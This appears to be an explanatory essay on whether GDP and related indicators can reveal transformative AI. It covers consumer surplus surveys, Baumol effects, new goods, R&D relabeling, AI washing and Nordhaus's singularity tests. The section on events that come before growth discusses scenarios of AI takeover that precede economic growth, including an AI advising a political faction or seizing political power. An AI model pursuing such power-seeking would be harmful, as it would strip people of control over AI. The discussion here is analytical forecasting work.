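About 15.5 million people were paying for ChatGPT's standard plan in May 2025, according to Coyle and Poquiz, while about 400 million used it every week. GDP includes the subscriptions but not the value of what free users received. Suppose an AI company spends $10 of investors' money on cloud computing to answer free users' questions. The cloud company's value added rises by $10, and the AI company's falls by $10 because it has a cost and no sale to offset it. GDP doesn't change, however useful the answers were.

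AI can also move work from firms to households. When a family does its tax return with a chatbot instead of paying an accountant, GDP no longer counts the work. Statisticians estimate the value of unpaid household work in separate accounts, but Coyle and Poquiz point out that these estimates are based mainly on the labor that goes into it. If a family that already did its own return now spends one hour on it instead of ten, at $20 an hour, the estimate falls from $200 to $20 although the return is just as good. Statisticians often value government services at cost too, so an office that handles the same number of claims with half the staff can appear to produce less.

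### What would people want for giving up AI?

One way to value free services is to estimate consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Economists at Stanford and elsewhere have proposed a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) that would add this surplus to the national accounts.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots. They asked each American in their survey one question, which was whether the person would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a certain sum. The sum varied at random between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each sum traces out a demand curve. The median valuation is the sum that half of users would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500. Then:

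yearly consumer surplus = mean monthly valuation × number of users × 12

| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 | slightly lower than in March |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 | – |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million | – |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The July 2026 total comes from *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that updates the estimate. The total has grown since March because AI gained new users, even though the average user valued it slightly less than before.

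The method has a big advantage over spending data because the question is about a counterfactual. People who would lose little by switching back to a search engine should ask for little money to give up AI, so the answers already account for what AI replaced.

The answers may not be reliable, though, because the AI survey's question was hypothetical and nobody had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, offered people real compensation for going without Facebook. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *GDP-B*, also gave people a reason to answer truthfully in experiments on Facebook and smartphone cameras. The AI paper lists the hypothetical question as a limitation but adds that any bias probably affects every survey alike, which would make the change over time more reliable than the level.

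The total also depends heavily on a minority of users. In March 2026, 12 percent turned down even $500. If each of them valued AI at exactly $500 a month, they would account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user valued AI as the median user does, consumer surplus would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The paper concludes that users get most of the benefit, since $172 billion far exceeds its $14.2 billion figure for worldwide consumer revenue, but $16 billion would be only slightly more than that revenue. The true total could also be higher than $172 billion, since some of the people who refused $500 would presumably have refused $1,000.

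Estimates for a single year have also changed a lot. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Avinash Collis put the benefit for 2024 at around $50 billion. Slides by Collis give $97 billion for the same year, based on a value of $98 a month, the same average as in the July 2025 survey. A small survey in December 2024 found a median of only 52 cents.

Adding these figures to GDP would also probably count some value twice. Almost half of the people surveyed used AI for work, and some of what they value is probably already in GDP through their employers' output or their own pay. The measure would also be incomplete if it added consumer surplus for only a few free products, because every good generates it, as the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) notes. Electricity, for example, is worth far more to most households than what they pay for it.

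Even if the figures are taken at face value, consumer surplus from AI rose by only $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of American GDP. Counting that increase in GDP would raise measured growth by roughly 0.2 percentage points, so leaving out free household use hasn't hidden a transformation so far.

### A $200 letter for nothing

Free AI can also lower GDP by replacing something people used to buy. Hulten and Nakamura call this output-saving technical change in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (2017). Total factor productivity captures the gain when firms make the same product with fewer inputs, but not when a household gets the same result with fewer purchases.

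The two economists were trying to explain a slowdown in the growth of real consumption per person. *Discussant Comments* (Moulton, 2017) reports that this growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.1 percent in 2004–2016. Many people suspected that free internet services accounted for part of the drop.

Suppose a tenant pays a lawyer $200 for a letter demanding the return of a deposit. Next time, a free chatbot writes an equally good letter. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the lawyer buys nothing from other businesses.

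| Stage | Legal fees | Other purchases | GDP | Value of everything the tenant has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer writes the letter | $200 | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| The chatbot writes it, and the tenant keeps the money | $0 | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| The tenant spends the money, and the lawyer's time goes into what the tenant buys | $0 | $200 | $200 | $400 |

On the day of the switch, GDP falls by $200 and the tenant is no worse off. A price index doesn't correct this, because other lawyers still charge $200, so statisticians record an unchanged price and one letter fewer. Once the tenant has spent the money and the lawyer has found other productive work, GDP is back where it started, although the tenant now has both the letter and $200 of other things. Hulten and Nakamura's "expanded GDP" adds the value of the letter missing from GDP.

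Now suppose the lawyer uses AI to write the letter faster and charges $20. The tenant has $180 left to spend on other things. Statisticians still count one letter, now at a lower price, so real GDP rises by about $180 once the lawyer uses the spare time to produce something else. GDP therefore includes the improvement if a lawyer sells the letter, but leaves out almost the same improvement if the chatbot provides it for free. Coyle and Poquiz expect similar effects in medical triage, though they note that total output may eventually rise as the economy adjusts.

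GDP can miss only a limited amount of growth when free AI replaces paid services. For it to miss 20 percent growth in one year, people would have to stop paying for services worth a fifth of GDP within that year. They would spend the money elsewhere, so GDP might look normal, but the receipts of law firms, accountants and clinics would collapse.

### Spending moves to what AI doesn't improve

GDP can also grow slowly even when the statistics are correct. Real GDP growth is the average output growth of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. When a product gets much cheaper, its share of spending often shrinks, and so does its weight. The economist William Baumol made this argument famous, and "Baumol's cost disease" is the tendency of slowly improving services, such as nursing, to take up a growing share of spending.

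Suppose an economy produces only software and nursing care. Half its workers are in each industry, and people always want the two in equal amounts. AI raises each software worker's output by 50 percent a year, while each nurse's output rises by 1 percent. Software needs fewer and fewer workers, and the rest become nurses.

| Year | Software output per worker (start = 1) | Software's share of spending | Real GDP growth that year |
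|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 21% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 2% | 1.9% |

After ten years a software worker produces almost 58 times as much, but the economy is only 2.2 times as large and growing by less than 2 percent a year. Software's share of spending is small by then because software has become so cheap, so a forecaster who looked only at year 10 might mistake AI for a minor industry.

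If people consume goods and services in fixed proportions, making those that account for a share s of spending free multiplies total output by 1 ÷ (1 − s). Output doubles if s is half. It rises tenfold if s is 90 percent, which would mean growth of 26 percent a year if it happened over ten years. The gains are larger if people are willing to replace nursing with software. So slow sectors prevent explosive growth only while they make up a large part of the economy.

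Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford apply the same reasoning to tasks within production. Jones uses the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because one seal failed, to illustrate a "weak link." According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he also points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

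Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their account, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. But each task that moves makes the remaining human tasks a tighter constraint on growth.

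The paper's projections vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites one in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, with automation happening earlier than Jones assumes. Both sides can accept the weak-links arithmetic and still disagree this much because the result depends on how soon AI takes over the last human tasks.

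### New goods after full automation

Baumol's argument requires some work that AI can't do cheaply, but Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that measured growth could stay low even if machines did everything. Trammell's 2023 review with Korinek had concluded that full automation would raise growth dramatically. Trammell still thinks very fast growth is plausible, but no longer thinks it follows from full automation.

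GDP growth could stay low because AI would also create new kinds of goods. If people move their spending to new goods whose output grows slowly, the average growth rate falls, even though everyone has more of everything. Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) works through a case with two goods, such as gadgets and space trips. At first there are only gadgets. Each time the number of gadgets doubles, the value of an additional gadget halves, so people eventually want to put all extra capacity into trips.

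| Period | Growth in gadgets | Growth in space trips | Gadgets' share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2% | – | 100% | 2% |
| First 14 years after | 0% | from 0 to 66 units per gadget | falls to 1/67 | 30% |
| From then on | 100% | 0% | 1/67 | 1.5% |

In the last period, machines double the output of gadgets every year, but gadgets are only 1/67 of spending, so real GDP grows by about 1.5 percent a year (100 ÷ 67). If nobody had invented space trips, GDP would be growing by 100 percent a year, but people would be worse off.

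This example is less worrying for a forecaster than it looks, because real GDP first grows 67-fold in 14 years. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives a version without that boom. Food output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and their output soon grows by only 1 percent a year. As people come to care less about additional food, their spending shifts to quartets, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent. People still have as much food as they would have had without quartets, plus music. If the quartets later vanished, people would have the same food as in a world that never had quartets, but real GDP would be lower than in that world.

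Output of new goods might well grow slowly, because researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and firms that learn by producing learn little while a product is expensive and rare. Trammell compares this with books. Anyone can open unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so people spend their money on new books. Trammell tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

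Surveying consumer surplus wouldn't solve this. According to Trammell, a perfect GDP-B would correct for goods that arrive free or very cheap, but the quartets slow GDP growth even when their first price is exactly what people are willing to pay. Valuing all output at an earlier year's prices doesn't work either. If someone found a way to make caviar almost free and built cars that ran on it, GDP at the old prices would rise enormously without life changing much.

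In the discussion under the 2025 post, Jess Riedel objected that the result is "basically Baumol", because the slowdown comes from what people want and would occur even if the second good had always existed. Riedel saw little reason to expect AI to reveal stranger preferences than past technologies did, and thought growth would be fast as long as some people had unlimited wants. Trammell acknowledges in the post that the two arguments are close. They differ in that people often answer Baumol by saying that AI will eventually do every job, which doesn't address the problem of slow-growing new goods.

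There is also a strong argument on the other side. If robots can make everything, including robots, then

growth rate = share of output invested × robots that one robot can build in a year

If half of output goes into new robots and each robot can build two a year, the economy grows by 100 percent a year. Trammell thinks the physical limit is far higher and treats an enormous acceleration as a natural central case, but sees about a one-half chance that growth never rises more than tenfold. This combines a one-third chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches or human company, holds growth down with a one-in-four chance that growth stays below that level even if nothing does (⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½). Ten times today's rate is also Cotra's threshold for transformative AI, so by these odds there is an even chance that growth never exceeds the threshold, even though Trammell thinks full automation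 will probably happen.

### Events that come before growth

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This could come before growth speeds up, at the same time, or years later.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a takeover might come before growth speeds up. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run couldn't replace many workers, but it could advise a political faction. The lag between new capabilities and growth also leaves time for a takeover, since Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments might also keep the best systems for themselves. Jones's work on weak links adds another reason, since the links that slow growth can also make harm easier. Breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so a person with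 an AI that is superhuman at software could do great damage by hacking the financial system.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output had not clearly left its old trend. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to this example, and Kokotajlo takes the objection seriously. One reason for doubt is that growth in Europe had already changed. In the Maddison Project's data, Britain's population grew by about 0.1 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.4 percent between 1500 and 1700.

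Christiano took the opposing view in a 2018 post, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year. If he is right, somewhat weaker AI will visibly transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrive, so flat GDP suggests that those systems are at least a few years away. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

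History mostly fits that pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, added that growth may even slow at first, as in the J-curve. Christiano was unconvinced. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the post, he replied that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so firms could use each generation to speed up the economy before a much better one appears. The gap between code written with AI and software released is some evidence against Christiano's argument.

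Another objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to seize control, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that speeding up the whole economy might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks (an illustrative figure), and that AI able to do that many might already be able to do the dangerous ones. The same revision accepts the market value of leading AI companies as a better warning sign than GDP, but share prices would also rise in a bubble.

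GDP could give little warning of a transformation even if AI progresses gradually, according to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy starts at 0.1 percent of GDP and triples every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. GDP grows by 2.2 percent in the first year and 3.7 percent in the third, which would not look like a transformation. Growth then reaches 7, 16, 38 and 80 percent in the next four years. This only just meets Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff, that output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If the AI-driven part grew much faster, the condition would fail, even if AI had been improving steadily.

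### What could still count against transformative AI?

Each of these arguments makes flat GDP more likely even when transformation is close, so each weakens flat GDP as evidence against transformative AI. Accepting all of them without limits would make flat GDP useless as evidence, because GDP would look the same whether or not transformation was close.

Anyone who accepts all of these arguments cannot consistently use GDP as supporting evidence either. If flat growth is uninformative about AI, so is a quarter of 4.3 percent growth. It is more useful to test what each argument predicts outside GDP.

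| Why GDP might stay flat | What should change instead | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Free AI replaces paid services | Receipts fall in those services, though people still get the letters and tax returns they need | Receipts keep growing as usual |
| Weak links hold back growth | Prices and spending shares fall where AI does well, and workers move to slower sectors | Prices and workers stay where they were |
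| New goods dilute growth | Output of older goods grows extremely fast | Output of older goods grows at its usual rate |
| Decisive events come first | AI gets much better at difficult work, including paid work | Progress on such work stalls |

Only in the last row's scenario could every economic series look normal until the decisive event, so only evidence about what AI can do could refute it. The scenario is also a different kind of claim from the others, because an AI that seized political power without changing production would matter enormously but would not yet have transformed the economy.

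If transformation means growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, an economy that weak links hold to 3 percent growth hasn't been transformed, however impressive the machines are. Free services and new goods could hide from GDP a transformation that had already occurred, but it would still have large effects on receipts or on the output of older goods. So flat GDP, along with normal receipts and normal output of older goods, is strong evidence that AI hasn't transformed the economy yet. It is much weaker evidence about the next five years, because in the tripling example growth rose from 3.7 percent to 80 percent in four years.

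## How have researchers detected relabeling elsewhere?

Flat GDP suggests that AI hasn't transformed the economy yet, but a forecaster can't use it to determine whether a particular jump in AI spending is new activity. Economists have studied a similar problem in research and development (R&D) for decades. Governments reward firms for doing research, which gives firms a reason to call other things research. Investors now reward firms for doing AI, and several of the methods for detecting relabeled R&D carry over.

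### Firms just above a tax threshold

From 2008, China's InnoCom program taxed profits at 15 percent instead of 25 percent for qualifying firms that spent enough of their revenue on research. The threshold was 6 percent of sales for small firms, 4 percent for medium firms and 3 percent for large firms. A large firm that raised its reported share from 2.9 to 3 percent could therefore apply for the lower rate on all its profits.

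Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Far more firms than expected reported research spending just above the tax-cut threshold for their size, and they didn't cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates and did not cluster anywhere. Once the government abolished those rates, they clustered at the 3 percent threshold too.

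Clustering shows that firms responded to the tax cut, but not that they did more research. To check whether they did, the economists used the fact that Chinese accounting records research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and travel. A firm can relabel a manager's salary as research by moving it from one line to another. If firms did this, their other administrative expenses should fall exactly where reported research reaches the threshold.

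At the 3 percent threshold, large firms' other administrative expenses drop by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they need to qualify. Small and medium firms show drops of 1.4 and 1.3 percent of sales at their own thresholds. Firms show no drop at thresholds that apply to other sizes, and their sales and other costs don't jump at their own threshold.

The firms that chose to qualify differed from the others, so the drop alone doesn't measure how much they relabeled. Chen and colleagues therefore modeled each firm's choice between doing more research and relabeling, which risks a penalty. They fitted the model to large firms, which do most of the research. On average, participating firms had relabeled 24.2 percent of the research they reported. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth.

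Real research rose as well, by 16.4 percent at the median participating firm. As a rough illustration of the two figures together, suppose a firm with $1,000 of sales reports $30 of research to the tax office. About $7.30 of that is relabeled, so real research is $22.70, up from about $19.50 without the program. The program has therefore raised reported research by $10.50 but real research by only $3.20. Relabeling makes up a quarter of the reported total but about 70 percent of the increase, which is what forecasters usually look at.

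A firm might really cut its office costs to pay for more research, which would look the same as relabeling in the tax data. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop in office costs was real, and the other results hardly changed. A much larger real share would lower the relabeling estimate.

Relabeling can also make a technology look less productive than it is. Chen and colleagues attribute the apparently low return on Chinese research to other spending that was reported as research. Similarly, if firms rename ordinary software "AI", a study that relates productivity to reported AI spending will underestimate the effect of real AI.

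### Looking for the AI money in other accounts

The equivalent test for AI is whether other expenses fall when a firm's AI spending rises. The table shows what a firm's accounts would look like in three cases.

| What the firm does | AI spending | Other software spending | Total | Payments to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassifies a $20 product as AI | +$20 | −$20 | $0 | Same vendor, same amount |
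| Drops a $20 product and buys AI | +$20 | −$20 | $0 | One vendor loses $20, another gains it |
| Adds $20 of AI to its budget | +$20 | $0 | +$20 | A vendor gains $20, nobody loses |

The first two rows have identical category totals, so separating relabeling from budget reallocation requires records of individual payments. The third row still doesn't prove genuine expansion, because the firm might otherwise have spent the $20 on something else.

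*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used such records from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses. The study covers firms that were hiring through online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, before ChatGPT came out. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

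Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. The heaviest users cut freelance spending the most and raised AI spending the most. For each dollar they cut, they spent about 3 cents more on AI. The next-heaviest users spent 30 cents more, ten times as much. Neither figure includes the cost of engineers or computers that firms may have needed to use the AI.

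Part of the fall probably had nothing to do with AI. Stevens ranked firms by their freelance spending in spring 2022, and a firm that had just hired freelancers for a one-off project would rank high and spend less later even without AI. The heaviest users of freelancers had spent significantly more in late 2021 than in early 2022, so the decline seems to have started before ChatGPT.

Cuts in freelance spending also can't have been the main source of the money spent on AI. Freelancers' share of spending fell by 0.52 percentage points while AI's share rose by 2.85, so they account for at most 18 percent of the change. The remaining 2.33 points came from the shares of other expenses, which Stevens didn't examine. A fuller test would track software, consulting and payroll in the same payment records.

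AI budgets have no legal threshold like the Chinese ones, so researchers can't look for a sudden break at 3 percent of sales. A similar threshold could arise if many firms promised investors to spend a fixed share of revenue on AI. Clustering just above that share, along with a drop in ordinary software spending, would point to relabeling.

### Would firms have spent the money anyway?

Economists call a subsidy "additional" to the extent that it causes spending that wouldn't have happened without it:

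additionality = (research with the subsidy − research without it) ÷ subsidy

Suppose a firm plans to spend $50 on research and then receives a $10 grant. If its research rises to $60, additionality is 1. If it still does $50 of research and keeps $10 of its own money, additionality is 0, and the grant has crowded out private spending. If the grant makes a larger project worthwhile and research rises to $65, additionality is 1.5.

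Firms that didn't get the subsidy are a poor guide to how much research subsidized firms would have done without it. In Chen and colleagues' model, participating firms were 13.5 percent more productive than comparable firms that stayed out, and they also found it easier to expand their research. Comparing the two groups would therefore credit the program with some research that the better firms would have done anyway. The model instead compares each firm with itself without the tax cut, so the 16.4 percent rise in real research is an estimate of what the tax cut added.

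Chen and colleagues also simulated an ordinary research tax credit, which pays a firm for each extra dollar of research it reports. With the same rate of relabeling as under InnoCom, the credit led mostly to relabeling and very little new research. Because every firm can claim the credit, tax inspectors have more trouble checking all the claims. The label "AI" resembles the credit more than InnoCom's threshold, since any firm can apply it to any amount of spending.

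Data centers raise the same question because American states offer incentives to attract them. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* concludes that these incentives may be poorly targeted and that data centers create fewer local jobs than the industry's advocates claim. Estimates are too high when they ignore growth already under way. If a county was adding 500 jobs a year and adds 600 in the year a data center opens, the data center's contribution is closer to 100 than to 600.

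Researchers who survey technology executives about whether their AI money is new are also asking about additionality, but the answers depend on each executive's guess about what would have happened otherwise. A grant or discount with an eligibility rule would give better evidence. Suppose a vendor gives free AI credits to companies with fewer than 50 employees. Researchers could compare companies with 48 and 52 employees, which should otherwise be similar, to see whether the credits raised total technology spending or only the AI portion. They would need payment records and exact employee counts, and would have to check that companies weren't staying small to qualify.

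### Sales taken from rivals

Firm-level studies can mistake moved sales for growth. Suppose a retailer uses AI to improve its marketing and gains $10 million in sales, $6 million of it from a competitor that doesn't use AI. A study comparing the change in each firm's sales would find a gap of $16 million. Their combined sales have risen by only $4 million, and even that may have come from other shops.

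Economists call this business stealing, and it's hard to measure because a firm's research can also help other firms, which learn from it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close firms are in two ways. Firms are close in technology if they patent similar things, and close in product markets if they sell similar things. A maker of car radar and a maker of phones may share a technology but no customers. For each firm, the economists calculated two totals:

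knowledge from others = sum over other firms of (closeness in technology × their research)

pressure from rivals = sum over other firms of (closeness in product markets × their research)

If knowledge spreads, a firm should do better when the first total grows, and if rivals steal business, it should do worse when the second grows. But firms in a promising field may all increase their research and sales together. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which affect the cost of research for reasons largely unrelated to how promising a field is.

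They found that the knowledge effect was larger. Research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it, even after allowing for business stealing. That result may not hold for AI use, because competitors can learn from a research project but gain nothing when a shop uses a chatbot to write better advertisements.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the data that a similar study of AI would need. In a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function. Of these firms, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, the most common use and the one where a gain is most likely to come at a competitor's expense. Firms that used AI more broadly performed better, but this may be because well-run firms adopt more AI, and the result doesn't show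 what happened to their rivals. A test of business stealing would also include the AI use of each firm's closest competitors. If a firm's sales fell as its competitors adopted AI, the adopters' gains would partly be sales taken from that firm.

A simpler check is to compare firm-level gains with industry totals. If AI users make 30 percent of an industry's sales and AI raises their sales by 10 percent, the industry's sales should be about 3 percent higher than they would have been without AI, as long as none of the gain came from other firms in the industry. If the industry grows only at its old rate, the users probably took the sales from those firms, or the firm-level estimate was wrong. The industry figures from Soto and colleagues, described earlier, allow the same check on productivity gains.

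Firm-level results on investment can look very different from the totals. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, find that the recent growth in capital and research spending by American public companies came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI on their earnings calls. A firm-level study would find a large gap between optimistic companies and the rest, but that gap would not be enough to tell whether the optimists bid workers and equipment away from other firms or whether those firms would have held back anyway. Optimism may also be partly a result of the spending, since a company that is building data centers has a strong incentive to praise AI.

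### Spending above the old trend

Another way to estimate the counterfactual is to extend an old trend and treat everything above it as the effect of the new technology. Furman's estimate of the data center boom relies on this method. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, use it because the national accounts combine servers with office laptops and printers. They fitted a trend to computer investment from 2015 to 2022 and counted the excess as data center equipment:

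data center investment = data center buildings + (computer investment − its trend)

They checked the result against a database of construction projects that lists each data center's planned cost, usually including equipment. They spread each project's cost evenly over its construction period and assumed that about a third of planned projects never start. The total came close to the estimate from the trend. This supports the equipment figure well but the buildings figure less strongly, because the Census Bureau picks the projects for its official construction survey from the same database.

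The trend gets less reliable every year. Suppose firms bought $100 billion of computers in 2022 and the trend adds $4 billion a year, reaching $116 billion in 2026. If actual purchases in 2026 are $300 billion, the method attributes the other $184 billion to data centers. But suppose ordinary purchases grew by $10 billion a year for reasons unrelated to data centers, reaching $140 billion. Data center purchases were then only $160 billion, and the estimate is 15 percent too high. The error grew from $6 billion in the first year to $24 billion in the fourth.

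Brandsaas and colleagues acknowledge that unusually large purchases of laptops would distort their figure. Higher prices have a similar effect, because paying more for the same laptops also pushes spending above the trend. Soto and colleagues describe the excess as a way to approximate AI investment, but warn that other trends will increasingly contaminate it. Calling the excess "AI" goes further than Brandsaas and colleagues do, since data centers also store files and run ordinary websites.

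The method has an advantage, though, in separating new spending from moved spending. Suppose the trend correctly predicts $116 billion of computer spending without the boom, data centers buy $190 billion of equipment, and high prices lead other firms to buy only $110 billion. The excess over trend is $184 billion. This understates data center purchases but correctly measures how much the boom added to total computer spending, because it subtracts the $6 billion that other firms cut. It doesn't subtract money moved from other categories, such as spending on office buildings that were canceled.

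The same reasoning applies to software. Renaming a program "AI" raises AI revenue but leaves total software spending on its trend. A forecaster can therefore learn more from total software spending than from the part vendors call AI, if the trend is believable. The earlier estimate from Gartner's worldwide forecasts varied widely because that trend was uncertain.

### Firms that exaggerate their AI

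"AI washing" means exaggerating or inventing a firm's use of AI. This relabeling occurs in company statements rather than in accounts, and it affects any indicator based on those statements. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that datasets on firms' AI capture different things, such as real activity or investors' perceptions, and can lead to different conclusions.

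Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what 721 American public companies said about AI with whom they employed. The data run from 2016 to mid-2024 and leave out technology companies, which sell AI rather than just use it. Li used two measures:

AI talk = AI terms in managers' prepared remarks, weighted by how closely they relate to AI ÷ total words

AI staffing = jobs whose descriptions mention AI ÷ all jobs with descriptions

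The prepared remarks come from quarterly calls with investors, and the job descriptions from employees' résumés. Li kept only statements about current, in-house AI projects that needed employees with AI skills. A firm telling the truth should therefore have had such employees or soon hired them.

Firms' talk about AI on calls didn't predict their AI staffing, even two years later. Staffing, unlike talk, predicted how many AI patents a firm would file. Share prices rose in the days around calls with more AI talk, but over the next 180 trading days investors penalized firms that talked about AI without the staff to support it. Managers whose pay depended more on the share price were more likely to increase such talk.

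Employees can also exaggerate on their résumés. A data analyst who starts using the title "AI engineer" raises the firm's measured AI staffing without doing anything new. Li's second measure, which counts employees named as inventors on AI patents, is much harder to inflate and gives consistent results. But the study ends before most of the current boom, and a firm that rents AI through the cloud may need few specialists of its own.

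Companies are still tempted to exaggerate their AI activity. *Allbirds' 600% stock surge* (Dhanorkar, 2026) treats a sevenfold rise in the shoe company's share price as an example of AI washing. The St. Louis Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* (2024) found that executives were talking far more about AI without a similar rise in capital and research spending. By 2025 spending had risen to back up some of this talk, though Kalyani and Li trace the increase only to the largest companies.

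Statements about productivity are harder to check because most of them concern the future. CIO Dive reports a St. Louis Fed finding that about 95 percent of earnings-call discussion of AI and productivity was about future gains, compared with about 75 percent of productivity discussion that didn't involve AI. A forecaster can't compare statements about future gains with this year's accounts, and counting them measures expectations.

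Firms can also relabel layoffs. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* describes a survey in which nearly 60 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining job cuts or reduced hiring because it looked better than financial trouble. Only 9 percent said AI had fully replaced some roles, though 45 percent said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. Counting layoffs that companies blame on AI would therefore probably overstate how much labor AI has replaced, though it could also understate it by missing firms that hire fewer people without laying anyone off.

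## Which indicators have been proposed for AI?

Firms can easily exaggerate their use of AI, so some economists look for signs of transformation in figures that no single firm controls, such as the capital share of national income or the interest rate on government bonds. Others measure AI more directly, by asking firms whether they use it or by testing what it can do.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the tests that later trackers build on. His draft paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) defines a singularity as the point where growth passes 20 percent a year, which is about the same as the stricter definitions of transformative AI. Cheaper computing doesn't bring that point closer by itself. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but growth in the rest of the economy didn't speed up.

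Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labor and "information capital", meaning computers and software:

output = F(A × K, L)

Here K is the amount of information capital, A is how efficient each unit is, and L is labor. People save part of the output and use it to build more capital. Whether growth explodes depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily firms can use one in place of the other. In the standard version of such a model:

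capital income ÷ labor income = constant × (A × K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income, and effective capital per worker (A × K ÷ L) doubles. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to about 43 percent. If σ is 0.5, it falls to 25 percent, because the economy is short of workers and extra computers add little. With σ below 1, growth eventually slows to the rate the scarce input allows, as in the example of software and nurses. With σ above 1, capital's share rises toward 100 percent. Production then needs almost only information capital, which the economy can make more of, and growth speeds up without limit.

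In Nordhaus's simulation, σ is 1.25, labor is constant and A grows by 10 percent a year. Growth stays unremarkable for decades, then exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent. Raising that share from 40 to 80 percent takes an almost 8,000-fold rise in effective capital per worker if σ is 1.25, but only a 36-fold rise if σ is 2. A small error in σ can therefore shift the forecast date by decades.

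In the simulation, labor's share of income becomes tiny, but total income grows so much that wages still rise, and by year 80 they are growing by 200 percent a year. Nordhaus therefore did not look for a collapse in wages as a sign.

Nordhaus (2021) is the published article of the same title. Its verdicts in the table come from a summary on a discussion forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, and the others come from the draft.

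| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (σ above 1) | Unclear, since σ is close to 1 | 2017 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was slowing | 2021 |
| Capital's share of income heads toward 100% | Rising by about half a point a year, so about a century away | 2021 |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | No, it was slowly shrinking relative to output | 2021 |
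| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Its share was rising, but more than a century away | 2021 |
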